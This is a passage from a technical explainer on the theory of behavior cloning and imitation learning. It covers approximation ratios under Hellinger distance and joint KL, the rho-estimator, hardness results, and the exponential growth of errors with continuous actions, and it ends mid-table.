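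These guarantees are about matching the demonstrator as recorded, including any slips. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that should do as well as a clean expert but sees only noisy demonstrations, in which a draw from a noise distribution replaces the expert's action a fraction η of the time. The number of demonstrations an offline learner needs for an H-step task can then grow like (1−η)^(−H), even when the clean expert is in the model class and the learner knows the noise distribution. With η = 0.2 and 100 steps, only about one demonstration in 5 billion is free of noise. A model trained on text with typos can learn to write like the people who made them, but learning to write as those people would without typos may be far harder.

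### Experiments on the horizon

Foster and colleagues tested their prediction by training clones on tasks whose length they could vary. They used Walker2d, a task in the MuJoCo physics simulator in which a stick figure learns to walk, and BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. In both, the expert was a trained neural network that they made deterministic. The clone started from random weights but had the same architecture, so its model class contained the expert's policy. They also rescaled the rewards so that the expert's average return didn't grow with task length.

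As the task horizon H increased from 50 to 500 steps, the clone's loss relative to the expert stayed roughly constant in Walker2d and fell slightly in BeamRider. One proposed explanation is that longer demonstrations help because each one contains more examples of what the expert does.

In two other tasks, the loss grew with the horizon H. It grew slightly in a simple driving game and clearly in a task where a small GPT-2 model had to close a string of open brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute the growth in the bracket task to longer strings requiring a more complex policy, and therefore a larger policy class. They report that a standard proxy for complexity, based on the size of the expert network's weights, rose steeply with H for the brackets and only mildly for driving. This fits the theory, but the proxy is indirect, and they didn't vary complexity separately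 from length.

All these experts were neural networks that the clone could in principle copy exactly. The experiments therefore support the theorem under its assumptions, but they don't show how the loss would grow if the demonstrator were a person.

### The role of realizability

With the log-loss, the error of behavior cloning doesn't inevitably grow quadratically with the length of the task. Foster and colleagues therefore expect that when language models drift over long outputs, it is because the distribution is hard to learn well, for example due to the architecture, the data or the optimizer, and not because next-token prediction is fundamentally limited.

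The symmetry step holds for any two policies, whether or not the class contains the human's. Realizability is needed earlier, for the claim that more data makes D² small. Bagnell considers that assumption "generally far too strict", and in his racing game extra data never fixed the driving, which is the kind of failure one would expect without realizability. If the best policy in the class disagrees with the human at 1% of steps, spread evenly over a 100-step task, then ρ stays at 0.63 for every n. If mistakes are also permanent, that policy loses about 37 of the 100 steps, no matter how many demonstrations are collected.

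## How much does cloning multiply the approximation error?

If the human's policy lies outside the model class, a learner can at best return the closest policy in the class. Log-loss cloning doesn't always do that, even with unlimited data, and the gap between the policy it returns and the human's can grow with the length of the task.

Rohatgi and colleagues measure the shortfall with an agnostic guarantee, which is a bound that holds whether or not the human's policy is in the class. Writing π̂ for the learned policy, it has the form

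D²(P⋆, P^π̂) ≤ C_apx · min over π in Π of D²(P⋆, P^π) + estimation error

where D² is again the squared Hellinger distance between trajectory distributions. The minimum is the approximation error, and C_apx is the approximation ratio. It can't be below 1, because no learner that outputs a policy from Π can beat the best policy in Π.

Even with unlimited data, the bound doesn't fall below the approximation error times the ratio. If the approximation error is 0.001, that minimum is 0.001 when the ratio is 1 and 0.1 when the ratio is 100. In the realizable case, where the class contains the human's policy, the approximation error is zero, so the product is zero whatever the ratio. This is why a guarantee that doesn't depend on the horizon was possible in that case.

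### Why cloning can return the worse policy

Rohatgi and colleagues construct a class of two policies in which cloning returns the one that is further from the human. Here is their construction with numbers filled in. A human answers every prompt with 100 tokens, either all "a" or all "b":

| Prompt type | Share of prompts | Human's answer | Rare-failure policy | Frequent-slip policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
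| Rare | 0.1% | all b | writes b with probability 0.1 at each token | copies the human |
| Occasional | 23% | all a | copies the human | gets the first token wrong 20% of the time |
| Other | 76.9% | all a | copies the human | copies the human |

The rare-failure policy answers 0.1% of prompts incorrectly, and the frequent-slip policy answers 4.6% incorrectly. Their squared Hellinger distances from the human policy are 0.002 and 0.049, respectively.

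The log-loss ranks the two policies in the opposite order. On a rare prompt, the rare-failure policy has a loss of −log 0.1, or 2.3, at each of the 100 tokens, which adds up to 230 for the answer and averages 0.230 over all prompts. The frequent-slip policy has a loss of −log 0.8, or 0.223, on each occasional prompt, which averages 0.051 over all prompts. With 8,000 demonstrations, cloning returns the frequent-slip policy more than 99% of the time, and that policy's squared distance from the human is 24 times that of the best policy in the class.

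The two measures rank the policies differently because squared Hellinger distance has a maximum and log-loss doesn't. An answer that is certain to be wrong contributes a squared distance of 2 regardless of its length, but its log-loss grows with each token. The length of the answers can therefore determine which policy cloning returns. In this example, cloning with unlimited data would return the rare-failure policy if the answers had 22 tokens or fewer, and the other policy if they had more.

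When answers are longer, the second type of prompt can be more common in the same construction, so cloning's error grows. In general, the best policy in the class can be within a squared distance of ε² of the human policy, while cloning ends up at a squared distance of order min(1, ε²H). The minimum is needed only because the distance is bounded.

### When the ratio is infinite

The ratio has no upper limit if a model can give zero probability to something the human does. Suppose the class contains only two policies. The first matches the human exactly, except that on one prompt in a million it gives zero probability to a token the human writes. The second picks every token at random. The squared distance from the human's policy is about 0.000002 for the first policy and close to 2 for the second.

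Once the data include the one-in-a-million prompt, the near-perfect policy has infinite loss and cloning returns the random policy. With 1,000 demonstrations this happens about 0.1% of the time. With 10 million it is almost certain, so collecting more data makes the result worse.

Neural networks that choose tokens with a softmax, which turns each token's score into a probability, never give a token zero probability. If all scores lie between −B and B, every token has a probability of at least 1/(|A|e^(2B)), where |A| is the size of the vocabulary. This makes the ratio finite, but it can still be large. With 100,000 tokens and scores between −10 and 10, the logarithm of one over this minimum probability is about 31.5.

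### An upper bound on the ratio

To bound the ratio, Rohatgi and colleagues assume that π⋆(a|s)/π(a|s) is at most W for every policy in the class, every state and every action. They prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, up to a constant factor,

D²(P⋆, P^π̂) ≤ [log(|Π|/δ) + log W · log(1/δ)]/n + (H log W/δ) · min D²(P⋆, P^π)

so the approximation ratio is of order H log W/δ. The proof follows the best policy in the class, π̄, through three steps:

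1. Cloning returns a policy that fits the data at least as well as π̄ does. Apart from an estimation term, its squared distance from the human is therefore at most twice the average excess log-loss of π̄, meaning its loss minus the human's own.
2. At a single step, the expected excess log-loss of π̄ is at most about log W times its squared Hellinger distance at that step.
3. The squared distance at any one step is at most a constant times the squared distance over the whole trajectory. There are H steps, so the sum is at most of order H times the whole-trajectory distance.

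The factor 1/δ comes from unlucky samples. Take the same two policies, but let the frequent-slip policy slip on every prompt that isn't rare, and let rare prompts make up only 0.043% of the total. With unlimited data, cloning would return the rare-failure policy, whose average loss is 0.1, compared with 0.223 for the frequent-slip policy. But with only 230 demonstrations, there is a 9.5% chance that at least one has a rare prompt, and a single one adds 230 to the rare-failure policy's total loss. The frequent-slip policy's total is about 51, so cloning returns that policy instead, even though its squared distance is more than 240 times that of the best policy.

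More data fixes this kind of failure. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a version of the bound without 1/δ in the ratio, but with an extra factor of H in the estimation error. With unlimited data, the ratio is therefore at most of order H log W. This can't be improved for unmodified log-loss cloning, because in the example with 100-token answers the ratio stays proportional to H log W for any amount of data.

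These are worst-case results over all tasks, model classes and human policies, so they don't show that a transformer trained on ordinary text has a ratio near H log W.

### What the ratio means for return

Total variation is at most D, the unsquared Hellinger distance, so the lost return is at most R · D. Multiplying D² by H therefore multiplies this bound by √H. For a deterministic human, the earlier bound of 4R · D² also applies. That bound is multiplied by the full factor of H, but it starts from a much smaller number.

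Suppose the best policy in the class has a squared distance of 0.0001 and the ratio is exactly H. The bounds on cloning's lost return are then:

| Steps, H | Squared distance after cloning | Any human | Deterministic human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.10R | 0.04R |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.32R | 0.40R |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.00R | 4.00R |

For the best policy itself, the same bounds are 0.01R and 0.0004R at every length. Both bounds hold when the human policy is deterministic, so the smaller one applies. At 10,000 steps neither is useful, since no policy can lose more than R.

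This table fixes the approximation error at 0.0001 to isolate the effect of the ratio. In most tasks it would grow with H too, because a longer trajectory offers more chances to differ from the human.

### A bound under chi-squared misspecification

The three-part bound of Foster and colleagues has no factor of H in its misspecification term. The stricter divergence in that term is the chi-squared divergence,

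χ²(P⋆ ‖ P^π) = Σ (P⋆ − P^π)²/P^π

where the sum runs over trajectories. With unlimited data, the squared Hellinger distance between cloning and the human is at most a constant times the smallest chi-squared divergence in the class.

But this divergence can be enormous for a policy that is good by other standards. It divides by the model's probability for the whole trajectory, so it is infinite if the model gives zero probability to any trajectory the human might take. Even small errors compound, because 1 + χ² multiplies across independent steps. Suppose a human flips a fair coin to choose between two buttons at each step, and a model presses the left one 52.2% of the time. The chi-squared divergence is 0.002 for one press, 0.22 for 100 presses and 6.4 for 1,000. The value for 1,000 presses exceeds the maximum squared Hellinger distance, so the bound gives no information there.

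The density-ratio assumption doesn't give a useful way to convert one measure to the other either. Rohatgi and colleagues note that converting directly from chi-squared to Hellinger distance would produce a ratio of about W^H. For W = 10 and H = 100 steps, that is 10¹⁰⁰, whereas H log W is about 230. Their proof avoids the W^H ratio by bounding the errors one step at a time.

### Measuring the error in joint KL

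Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, argue that the factor of H comes from the choice of Hellinger distance. Cloning minimizes log-loss, so they measure both the learner's error and the approximation error in joint KL, the forward KL between the human's and the model's distributions over whole sequences. It splits exactly into a sum over steps:

KL(P⋆ ‖ P^π) = Σₕ E[KL(π⋆(·|sₕ) ‖ π(·|sₕ))]

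where the average is over states that the human reaches. Squared Hellinger distance has no such identity. The sum of its per-step values can be anywhere from about a seventh of the whole-sequence value to H times that value, and this gap is where the factor of H enters.

Assume that log(π⋆/π) is at most G at every step, which is the earlier density-ratio assumption with G = log W. For a class with parameters shared across steps, Xu and colleagues prove that

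KL(P⋆ ‖ P^π̂) ≤ (1+η) · min KL(P⋆ ‖ P^π) + estimation error

for any η > 0. The estimation error is of order ((1+η)²/η) · (HG+1) log(|Π|/δ)/n. The approximation ratio is now a constant that can be as close to 1 as we like, and the horizon has moved into the estimation error. A task ten times as long takes about ten times as many demonstrations to keep the estimation error at the same level.

With unlimited data, the ratio in joint KL is exactly 1, because cloning then returns the policy with the smallest forward KL. The theorem adds a rate for finite data. The error shrinks like 1/n only if the ratio is allowed the slack η. Xu and colleagues show that if the ratio must be exactly 1, then in some problems every learner that outputs a policy from the class has, with constant probability, an extra error of order H/√n.

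They also prove that the factor of H in the estimation error is unavoidable when each step has its own parameters, even if the class contains the human's policy. Their extension of this lower bound to shared parameters is less convincing because it lets the human's policy fall outside the shared class, so the total error it bounds includes approximation error as well as estimation error.

### Both results can be true of the same policy

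The example with 100-token answers satisfies all of these theorems at once. The distances from the human are:

| Measure | Rare-failure policy | Frequent-slip policy |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.001 | 0.046 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.002 | 0.049 |
| Joint KL | 0.230 | 0.051 |
| Chi-squared | about 10⁹⁷ | 0.058 |

Cloning returns the frequent-slip policy. In joint KL and chi-squared, this is the closest policy in the class to the human policy, so cloning does not multiply the approximation error. In squared Hellinger distance, it is 24 times as far from the human policy as the alternative is, and in total variation it is 46 times as far.

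The size of the disagreement also matches the upper bound on the ratio. The rare-failure policy's joint KL is 115 times its squared Hellinger distance, and 115 is half of H log W. The second and third steps of the proof by Rohatgi and colleagues in effect convert Hellinger distance into KL, and H log W is the worst-case conversion factor.

Xu and colleagues call the linear growth of the ratio "a metric-induced artifact". The ratio does depend on how the error is measured, but cloning returns the same policy whichever measure is used. If the return is 1 for exactly the human's answer and 0 otherwise, the frequent-slip policy loses 0.046 and the rare-failure policy only 0.001. The KL ratio is 1 even though the class contains a policy with a far smaller loss than the cloned one. The data are enough to find that policy, since Rohatgi and colleagues show that a different algorithm, the ρ-estimator,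 has a constant ratio in squared Hellinger distance.

Still, the log-loss does not always select the worse policy. If the rare prompts were emergencies, and a wrong answer to one of them were more than 46 times as harmful as a wrong answer elsewhere, the frequent-slip policy would be preferable. The Hellinger comparison uses a single return scale for every trajectory and takes the worst case on that scale.

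Xu and colleagues give two reasons for preferring joint KL. Language-model training minimizes it, and a horizon factor does less harm in the estimation error, which more data can reduce, than in a ratio that multiplies a permanent error. The permanent error in joint KL usually depends on the horizon too, which weakens the second reason.

### A constant ratio doesn't give a constant floor

The error floor is the ratio times the approximation error, and joint KL adds up over steps. Xu and colleagues note that the best policy's error typically grows with the horizon H because a longer sequence is harder to match.

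Suppose the best policy in the class has a forward KL of 0.001 nats per step, where a nat is the unit of KL when we use natural logarithms. Its joint KL is then 0.001H. To turn this into a bound on return, Xu and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality, which states that total variation is at most √(KL/2). The last two columns show the actual total variation for two policies that both have exactly this KL:

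| Steps, H | Joint KL | Pinsker's bound | Error spread evenly | Error confined to rare prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.0004 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.0004 |
| 10,000 | 10 | none (2.24) | 0.97 | 0.0004 |

At 10,000 steps the formula gives 2.24, which is above the maximum of 1, so Pinsker's bound is uninformative even though the approximation ratio is 1. This happens once the joint KL reaches 2, which takes 2,000 steps at 0.001 nats per step, or about 24 tokens at the 0.083 nats per token estimated for Chinchilla.

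The "spread evenly" column is for the fair-coin human and the model that presses left 52.2% of the time. The model's probabilities for each press are close to the human's, but someone who sees 10,000 presses can nearly always tell whether the human or the model produced them. The "rare prompts" column is for a model that copies the human perfectly except on about one prompt in 2,300, where it gives each of the human's tokens a probability of only 0.1. Longer answers increase this second model's joint KL without making it wrong on more prompts.

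A per-step KL therefore doesn't determine how much return a policy can lose. At 10,000 steps, the same joint KL of 10 can allow a worst-case loss of 97% of the return or of 0.04%. Even when the KL is spread evenly across steps, if the return is the share of left presses, the expected difference is only about 0.022 for any number of steps.

### When the approximation ratio matters

Because squared Hellinger distance can't exceed 2, a ratio of H log W is informative only if the approximation error is below 2/(H log W). For 1,000 steps and W = 10, this threshold is less than 0.0009. To meet it, the best policy in the class would have to reproduce the human's distribution over whole trajectories almost perfectly, as the rare-failure policy does.

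If the errors are spread evenly, the best policy in the class can itself be far from the human, and then cloning can't multiply the distance by much. Suppose the model that presses left 52.2% of the time is the closest in its class. Its squared distance from the human is 0.05 after 100 presses, 0.44 after 1,000 and 1.84 after 10,000. At 10,000 presses, even the worst choice from the class is only 9% further away, so a better algorithm than cloning would hardly help, and the learner would need a class containing a policy closer to the human.

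Long texts may be closer to this case. Rohatgi and colleagues say it isn't clear that this kind of additive guarantee is meaningful for language-model pre-training. They ask whether another definition of misspecification would allow useful guarantees when even the best model is far from the human distribution.

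## Can a better offline algorithm avoid the multiplication?

Cloning can multiply the approximation error by about H log W, but the demonstrations contain enough information to avoid this. Rohatgi and colleagues prove this with the ρ-estimator, which the statisticians Baraud, Birgé and Sart developed for cases where the true distribution may lie outside the class. It uses the same demonstrations as cloning, with no practice runs and no queries to the human, and its approximation ratio is a constant. However, it requires too much computation to be practical for large model classes, and for some of them an efficient algorithm with a constant ratio probably doesn't exist.

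### Comparing policies in pairs

For a demonstrated trajectory, take the probability that policy π gives to all the human's actions and divide it by the probability that a rival policy π′ gives to them:

x = ∏ₕ π(aₕ|sₕ) / π′(aₕ|sₕ)

The ρ-estimator turns this ratio into a score:

τ(x) = (√(1/x) − 1) / (√(1/x) + 1)

The score is 0 if both policies fit the trajectory equally well, close to −1 if π fits it far better, and close to 1 if π′ does. Adding up the scores over all n demonstrations gives π's total against π′. Each policy has a worst total, against its strongest rival in the class, and the estimator returns the policy whose worst total is lowest:

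π̂ = argmin over π of max over π′ of Σᵢ τ(xᵢ)

As in cloning, the learner doesn't need to know the environment's transition probabilities, because they drop out of the calculation. STILE, another imitation algorithm that compares policies in pairs, does require them.

If we replaced τ(x) with −log x, the choice of rival would not matter and the method would become ordinary cloning. The important difference is that −log x has no upper limit, while τ(x) never exceeds 1.

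In the earlier example with 100-token answers, the rare-failure policy gets 0.1% of prompts wrong and the frequent-slip policy gets 4.6% wrong, but cloning returns the frequent-slip policy. Here is how much each type of prompt counts:

| | One rare prompt, against the rare-failure policy | One occasional prompt, against the frequent-slip policy | Occasional prompts needed to offset one rare prompt |
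|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | 230 | 0.223 | 1,032 |
| ρ-estimator | 1 | 0.056 | 18 |

The data contain about 230 occasional prompts for every rare one. That ratio is too low to change the log-loss ranking but more than high enough for the ρ-estimator to return the rare-failure policy. With 1,000-token answers, a rare prompt would count 2,303 in the log-loss and still 1 in the ρ-estimator. The ρ-estimator gives a trajectory a score of only 1 even if the policy assigns zero probability to something the human does in it.

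### Why the ratio is constant

Write d(π) for the squared Hellinger distance between the trajectories of π and the human's. When the trajectories come from the human, the average score of π against π′ satisfies

(3/8)·d(π) − 4·d(π′) ≤ average τ ≤ 4·d(π) − (3/8)·d(π′)

With unlimited data, the rest of the argument is short. Let π̄ be the best policy in the class.

1. By the right-hand inequality, the average score of π̄ against any rival is at most 4·d(π̄).
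2. The estimator returns a policy π̂ whose worst score is no higher than that of π̄. Its average score against π̄ is therefore also at most 4·d(π̄).
3. By the left-hand inequality, that same score is at least (3/8)·d(π̂) − 4·d(π̄). Combining the two gives d(π̂) ≤ 21.3·d(π̄).

For finite data, Rohatgi and colleagues prove a ratio of 68 and an estimation error of at most 192√2 · log(4|Π|/δ)/n. Neither contains H or W.

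These constants are large. For a million policies and δ = 0.05, the estimation bound takes about 99,000 demonstrations to fall to 0.05, compared with about 670 for cloning when the class contains the human's policy. The proof requires these constants, but the estimator can do much better than they suggest, as in the example above, where its actual ratio with unlimited data is 1.

### Why it is impractical for neural networks

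For a class of K policies, we can run the ρ-estimator by checking every pair, which takes time proportional to K²nH. The class of policies a neural network can represent is far too large for that. Training would instead require two simultaneous searches, one for a good policy and one for that policy's strongest rival.

The product over H steps causes another problem. Suppose two policies differ by 0.1 nats per token on a 1,000-token text, so the ratio x is e⁻¹⁰⁰. The score is then within 10⁻²¹ of 1, and small changes to the weights barely affect it, so gradient descent, which improves a network through many small changes, would get almost no signal from that text. The log-loss avoids both problems because it is computed without a rival policy and is a sum of separate terms, one for each token.

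### Selecting among several clones

The ρ-estimator takes little computation when there are only a few candidates, so Rohatgi and colleagues use it to choose among several cloned policies. They split the first half of the demonstrations into equal parts, clone a separate policy on each part, and then apply the ρ-estimator to the second half to select one.

Training several clones and picking one with the ρ-estimator protects against unlucky samples. In the earlier example with 230 demonstrations, a single rare prompt had a 9.5% chance of making cloning return a much worse policy. If we train six clones on separate sets of 230 demonstrations, the chance that all six are bad is less than one in a million. Another 1,380 demonstrations are easily enough for the ρ-estimator to pick a good clone. Cloning once on all 2,760 demonstrations would still return the worse policy about 12% of the time.

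Selection removes the factor 1/δ from the ratio without adding a factor of H to the estimation error. The ratio is still of order H log W, because selection can't produce a policy better than the best clone.

### Smoothing with the expert's probabilities

The factor log W comes from actions to which the model gives very little probability. Rohatgi and colleagues' second repair mixes a little of the expert's policy into the model's while computing the loss:

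maximize Σᵢ Σₕ log[(1−λ)·π(aₕⁱ|sₕⁱ) + λ·π⋆(aₕⁱ|sₕⁱ)], with λ = 1/(H²n)

The mixture gives each action at least λ times the expert's probability, so the loss on any action exceeds the expert's by at most log(1/λ). For 100 steps and 10,000 demonstrations, this limit is 18.4 per step. The ratio is then of order H log(Hn)/δ for any class, even one whose policies give some actions zero probability.

If the learner has the expert's probabilities, it can remove the factor of H as well by smoothing over whole trajectories:

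maximize Σᵢ log[∏ₕ π(aₕⁱ|sₕⁱ) + ∏ₕ π⋆(aₕⁱ|sₕⁱ)]

A complete trajectory can now add at most log 2, or about 0.69, to the loss, however long it is. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that minimizing this loss gives a constant ratio without a search for a rival, but they don't expect an efficient way to do so in general.

These methods suit distillation, where the expert is another network and we can compute the probability of each action it took. Humans can't give us these probabilities. We could estimate them with a second model trained on human data, but that model might be misspecified too.

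*Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) uses the trajectory-level version to bound the reverse KL from the student to the teacher. If the student is never more than e^B times as likely as the teacher to produce any trajectory, the ratio in this bound is of order B. The paper also proves that no algorithm with an equally small estimation error can improve on this by more than a constant factor. However, B can grow with the horizon, and the best guarantees for computationally efficient learners remain an open problem.

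### The next-token prediction barrier

Rohatgi and colleagues show that, without the trajectory-level product, the factor of H remains for a whole family of algorithms they call iterative learners. An iterative learner chooses its rule for step 1, then for step 2, and so on. When it chooses the rule for step h, it may use the human's exact policy for steps 1 to h and its own earlier choices, but nothing about what the human does later. The finished policy must belong to the model class.

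If each step has its own parameters, any algorithm that minimizes a sum of per-step losses is an iterative learner, because it can minimize each term separately. Iterative learners also include some interactive algorithms, such as Forward, which trains a separate policy for each step.

The proof uses a guessing game in which the prompts are random H-bit strings and the human answers every prompt with the same secret H-bit string. For each step, the learner picks a rule labeled with an H-bit string. The rule for step h outputs the h-th bit of its label, but it outputs an error symbol if the prompt equals the label or if the answer so far doesn't match the start of the label.

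The best policy in the class uses the secret string as its label at every step, so it fails only when the prompt equals the secret. An iterative learner must pick its first label after seeing only the first bit of the secret, so it has to guess the rest. At each later step, the next bit has a 50% chance of contradicting the current label and forcing the learner to switch to a new one. Each label it uses adds one prompt on which it fails. For H = 20, the best policy fails on one of the 1,048,576 possible prompts, while an iterative learner fails on at least 10.5 on average. The ratio grows in proportion to H, and more data can't help because the learner already has the human's exact policy for every step up to the current one.

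The approximation error in this game is only of order 2^(−H). For H = 100 that is about 10⁻³⁰, so multiplying it by 50 makes no practical difference. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether a construction with a larger error exists. For ordinary log-loss cloning, however, their earlier examples show a ratio of order H log W when the approximation error is as large as about 1/(H log W).

The theorem also uses a class with separate parameters at each step, whereas a transformer shares its weights across positions, so it doesn't rule out a better per-token loss for transformers. The theorem concerns Hellinger distance, and Xu and colleagues showed that plain cloning already has a ratio close to 1 in joint KL.

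Rohatgi and colleagues also asked whether interactive algorithms outside this family could overcome the barrier. Liu and colleagues give one that achieves a constant ratio in squared Hellinger distance when the teacher reveals its full action distribution in every state the student visits. But the algorithm stores and updates a weight for every policy in the class, so it is no easier to use with neural networks than the ρ-estimator.

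### A cryptographic obstacle

Perhaps an efficient algorithm of a completely different kind could achieve a constant ratio. Rohatgi and colleagues study this question for autoregressive linear models, in which the probability of the next token is proportional to

exp(θ · φ(prompt, tokens so far, next token))

Here φ is a fixed list of d features, and training adjusts only the d weights in θ. This is like training the last layer of a transformer while the rest stays frozen. Log-loss training is easy for this class because no local minima can trap it. Cloning with selection runs in polynomial time and has a ratio of order H if the scores and the vocabulary are bounded.

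If a standard kind of cryptographic assumption holds, then provably no polynomial-time algorithm can do dramatically better in general, even with only two possible tokens. The theorem rules out both a constant ratio and one that grows like a power of log H, even if the learner may output a policy from outside the class.

The assumption is that learning parities with noise is hard. In this problem, each example consists of n random bits and an extra bit that indicates whether a hidden subset of the n bits contains an odd number of ones. The extra bit is wrong a fixed fraction of the time, and the task is to find the hidden subset. The fastest known algorithm takes time 2^(O(n/log n)), and cryptographers have built encryption schemes on the problem's difficulty. The proof assumes that nearly exponential time is necessary, which is a stronger assumption than many of those schemes require.

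To connect this problem to imitation, the proof spreads the extra bit over a long answer. The demonstrator responds to each n-bit prompt with H tokens, each of which matches the hidden parity slightly more than half the time. For example, if 10,000 tokens each match it 51% of the time, the majority matches it about 98% of the time. Each token is so close to a coin flip that a linear model with small weights can approximate its probabilities on most prompts, so the class contains a policy close to the demonstrator's. An algorithm with a small ratio would have to find a policy nearly as close, and that policy would reveal the hidden subset.

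The theorem doesn't rule out moderate improvements, such as an efficient algorithm whose ratio is √H or depends on the number of features instead of the horizon. It also doesn't apply if the learner receives the expert's action probabilities.

### Trading computation for a smaller ratio

For binary tokens, Rohatgi and colleagues give an algorithm with a ratio of order H/K, where a larger K requires more data and computation. It has three parts:

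1. Divide each sequence into blocks of K tokens.
2. Apply the ρ-estimator to each block separately, conditioning on the prompt and all the earlier tokens.
3. Enlarge the class with a kernel method, which represents policies as functions in a much bigger space. In that space, the search for a policy and its strongest rival has a simple bowl-and-dome shape that gradient methods can solve.

Each block has a constant ratio, and the errors of the H/K blocks add up. The final policy may lie outside the original class.

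For any fixed K and bounded weights, the running time is polynomial in H. If K grows as the cube root of H, the ratio is of order H^(2/3), but the running time grows roughly like e^(H^(2/3)). The algorithm needs about (2^(B²+K)·H/ε)^(O(B²K)) demonstrations, where B bounds the size of the weights and features and ε is the extra error allowed. This number is large even for small blocks. With B = 1, K = 5, H = 100 and ε = 0.01, it is about 10²⁹ if the unstated constant in the exponent is 1.

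Learning in blocks may still be useful on its own. Rohatgi and colleagues compare it to tokenization, which merges several characters into one prediction, and roboticists already train policies that output several actions at a time.

### What the worst cases say about trained networks

These lower bounds show that some imitation problems are hard, but they don't show that imitating human behavior is one of them. Ordinary text probably doesn't resemble a noisy parity, and a neural network learns its own features, unlike the models in the hardness proof. The upper bounds are also hard to apply to language models, because on long texts even the best policy in the class may be far from the human policy.

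Selecting among clones is the easiest of these methods to try on real networks, because it needs only the probability that each trained model assigns to each held-out text. On long texts, most scores would be close to 1 or −1, so comparing two models would nearly amount to counting how many texts each one fits better. Rohatgi and colleagues' paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show whether models selected this way would write better than models selected by log-loss.

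A bounded score also has the drawback of limiting how much a rare situation can influence the choice of policy, even if a mistake in that situation would be a disaster.

The ρ-estimator's guarantee is uninformative if every good policy in the class solves every problem by a different route from the human's. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* cites a related result that offline imitation can't avoid a penalty that depends on how well the demonstrations cover the relevant states if the class doesn't contain the expert's policy.

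## Why can errors grow exponentially when actions are continuous?

If a human turns the steering wheel by 3.00 degrees and the learner turns it by 3.01, any method that counts disagreements scores this as badly as a turn in the opposite direction. With continuous actions, we therefore have to measure errors as distances. These distances can grow exponentially with the horizon, whereas the loss with discrete actions grew at most quadratically.

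### Why the discrete results fail

If two deterministic policies choose slightly different actions in every state, they never produce the same trajectory. However small the differences are, the total variation distance between their trajectory distributions is 1 and the squared Hellinger distance is 2, the highest possible values. The earlier bound of 4R · D² on the lost return is then 8R, which is too large to be useful.

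In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) consider a human whose action is an unknown function of a state between 0 and 1, and never changes by more than the state does. A learner can get within about 1/n of the human's action from n examples. But in the worst case, the probability that it exactly matches the human's action in a new state is 0, however large n is.

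Rounding each action to one of a finite set makes exact matches possible again, but Simchowitz and colleagues warn that the rounding error can compound exponentially. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) proves a bound for log-loss cloning on rounded actions that grows only quadratically with the horizon. The proof assumes that the environment is stable, in a sense similar to the one defined below, and that the rounded policies vary smoothly with the state.

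In this section, the on-expert error is the average distance between the learner's action and the human's in states the human reaches, summed over the H steps. The execution error is the extra cost the learner incurs when it acts alone. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and nearby states and actions have similar costs.

### Open-loop and closed-loop stability

Suppose a mistake leaves a robot 0.0001 away from where the human would have been. If each step multiplies this deviation by 1.1, it reaches about 1.4 after 100 steps. Making the first mistake ten times smaller delays this by only 24 steps. If each step instead multiplies the deviation by 0.9, the deviations at all steps sum to at most 0.0001/(1 − 0.9) = 0.001, however long the task is.

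The second kind of system is exponentially stable. The formal definition compares two runs in the same environment, with states s and s′ and actions a and a′. For some C ≥ 1 and some γ between 0 and 1, every such pair of runs must satisfy

‖sₜ₊₁ − s′ₜ₊₁‖ ≤ C γᵗ ‖s₁ − s′₁‖ + C Σₖ γ^(t−k) ‖aₖ − a′ₖ‖

where the sum runs over steps 1 to t. The effect of any past difference therefore fades exponentially.

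An environment is open-loop stable if this condition holds when the actions are fixed in advance. A policy and an environment are closed-loop stable together if the condition holds when the policy chooses each action based on the current state, and a and a′ are disturbances added to those actions. A pendulum hanging at rest with some friction is open-loop stable. A broom balanced upright on someone's palm is not, but the broom and a skilled person are closed-loop stable together.

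Errors do not grow exponentially if the learner is closed-loop stable with the environment. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the learner's execution error is then at most C(2+L)/(1−γ) times its on-expert error, where L bounds how fast the learner's action changes with the state. For C = 1, L = 1 and γ = 0.9, this factor is 30 for any horizon. But a learner can be unstable even if the environment is open-loop stable and the human is closed-loop stable.

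### The exponential lower bound

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this can happen in a setting that looks favorable:

- The human and the environment are deterministic and smooth.
- The environment is open-loop stable, and closed-loop stable with the human.
- The learner has n demonstrations, doesn't know how the environment responds to actions, and can't practice or ask questions.
- The learned policy is "simple", which means that its average action is a smooth function of the current state alone, and any noise it adds has the same distribution in every state.

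They construct a family of tasks in which the learner can make its on-expert error small. It can be of order εₙ, which shrinks as a power of n, for example 1/n. But for every algorithm that returns simple policies, at least one task in the family has an expected execution error of at least

c · min{1.05^H · εₙ, 1/(ML²)}

where L and M limit how steep and how curved the learned policy can be, and c doesn't depend on n or H. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

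The theorem covers every algorithm that uses only the demonstrations and returns a simple policy. That includes cloning and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the demonstrations, if it is done without practice runs. Knowing the cost function doesn't help, because it is the same in every task of the family. A second theorem shows that large errors occur with a probability that doesn't shrink as n or H grows, so rare disasters don't account for the average.

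### Two environments that need opposite corrections

The proof uses two environments that produce identical demonstrations. The state is a pair of numbers, y and z, and an action adds something to each. For one choice of the construction's parameter, the environments evolve as follows when the action is zero:

| | Next y | Next z |
|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 1.25y + 0.375z | −0.375y + 0.5z |
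| Environment 2 | −0.9375y + 0.375z | 0.5z |

Both environments are open-loop stable. The demonstrations start with y = 0. In either environment, the human adds −0.375z to y, so y stays at 0 and z halves at every step. The demonstrations therefore give no information about which environment the learner is in, or about how the human would react if y were not 0.

Now suppose an error makes y slightly different from 0. A smooth policy responds to a small y by adding roughly k·y, for some number k. If the learner also copies the human's response to z, the next y is (1.25 + k)y in environment 1 and (k − 0.9375)y in environment 2:

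| Learner's response, k | Growth of y per step in environment 1 | Growth of y per step in environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
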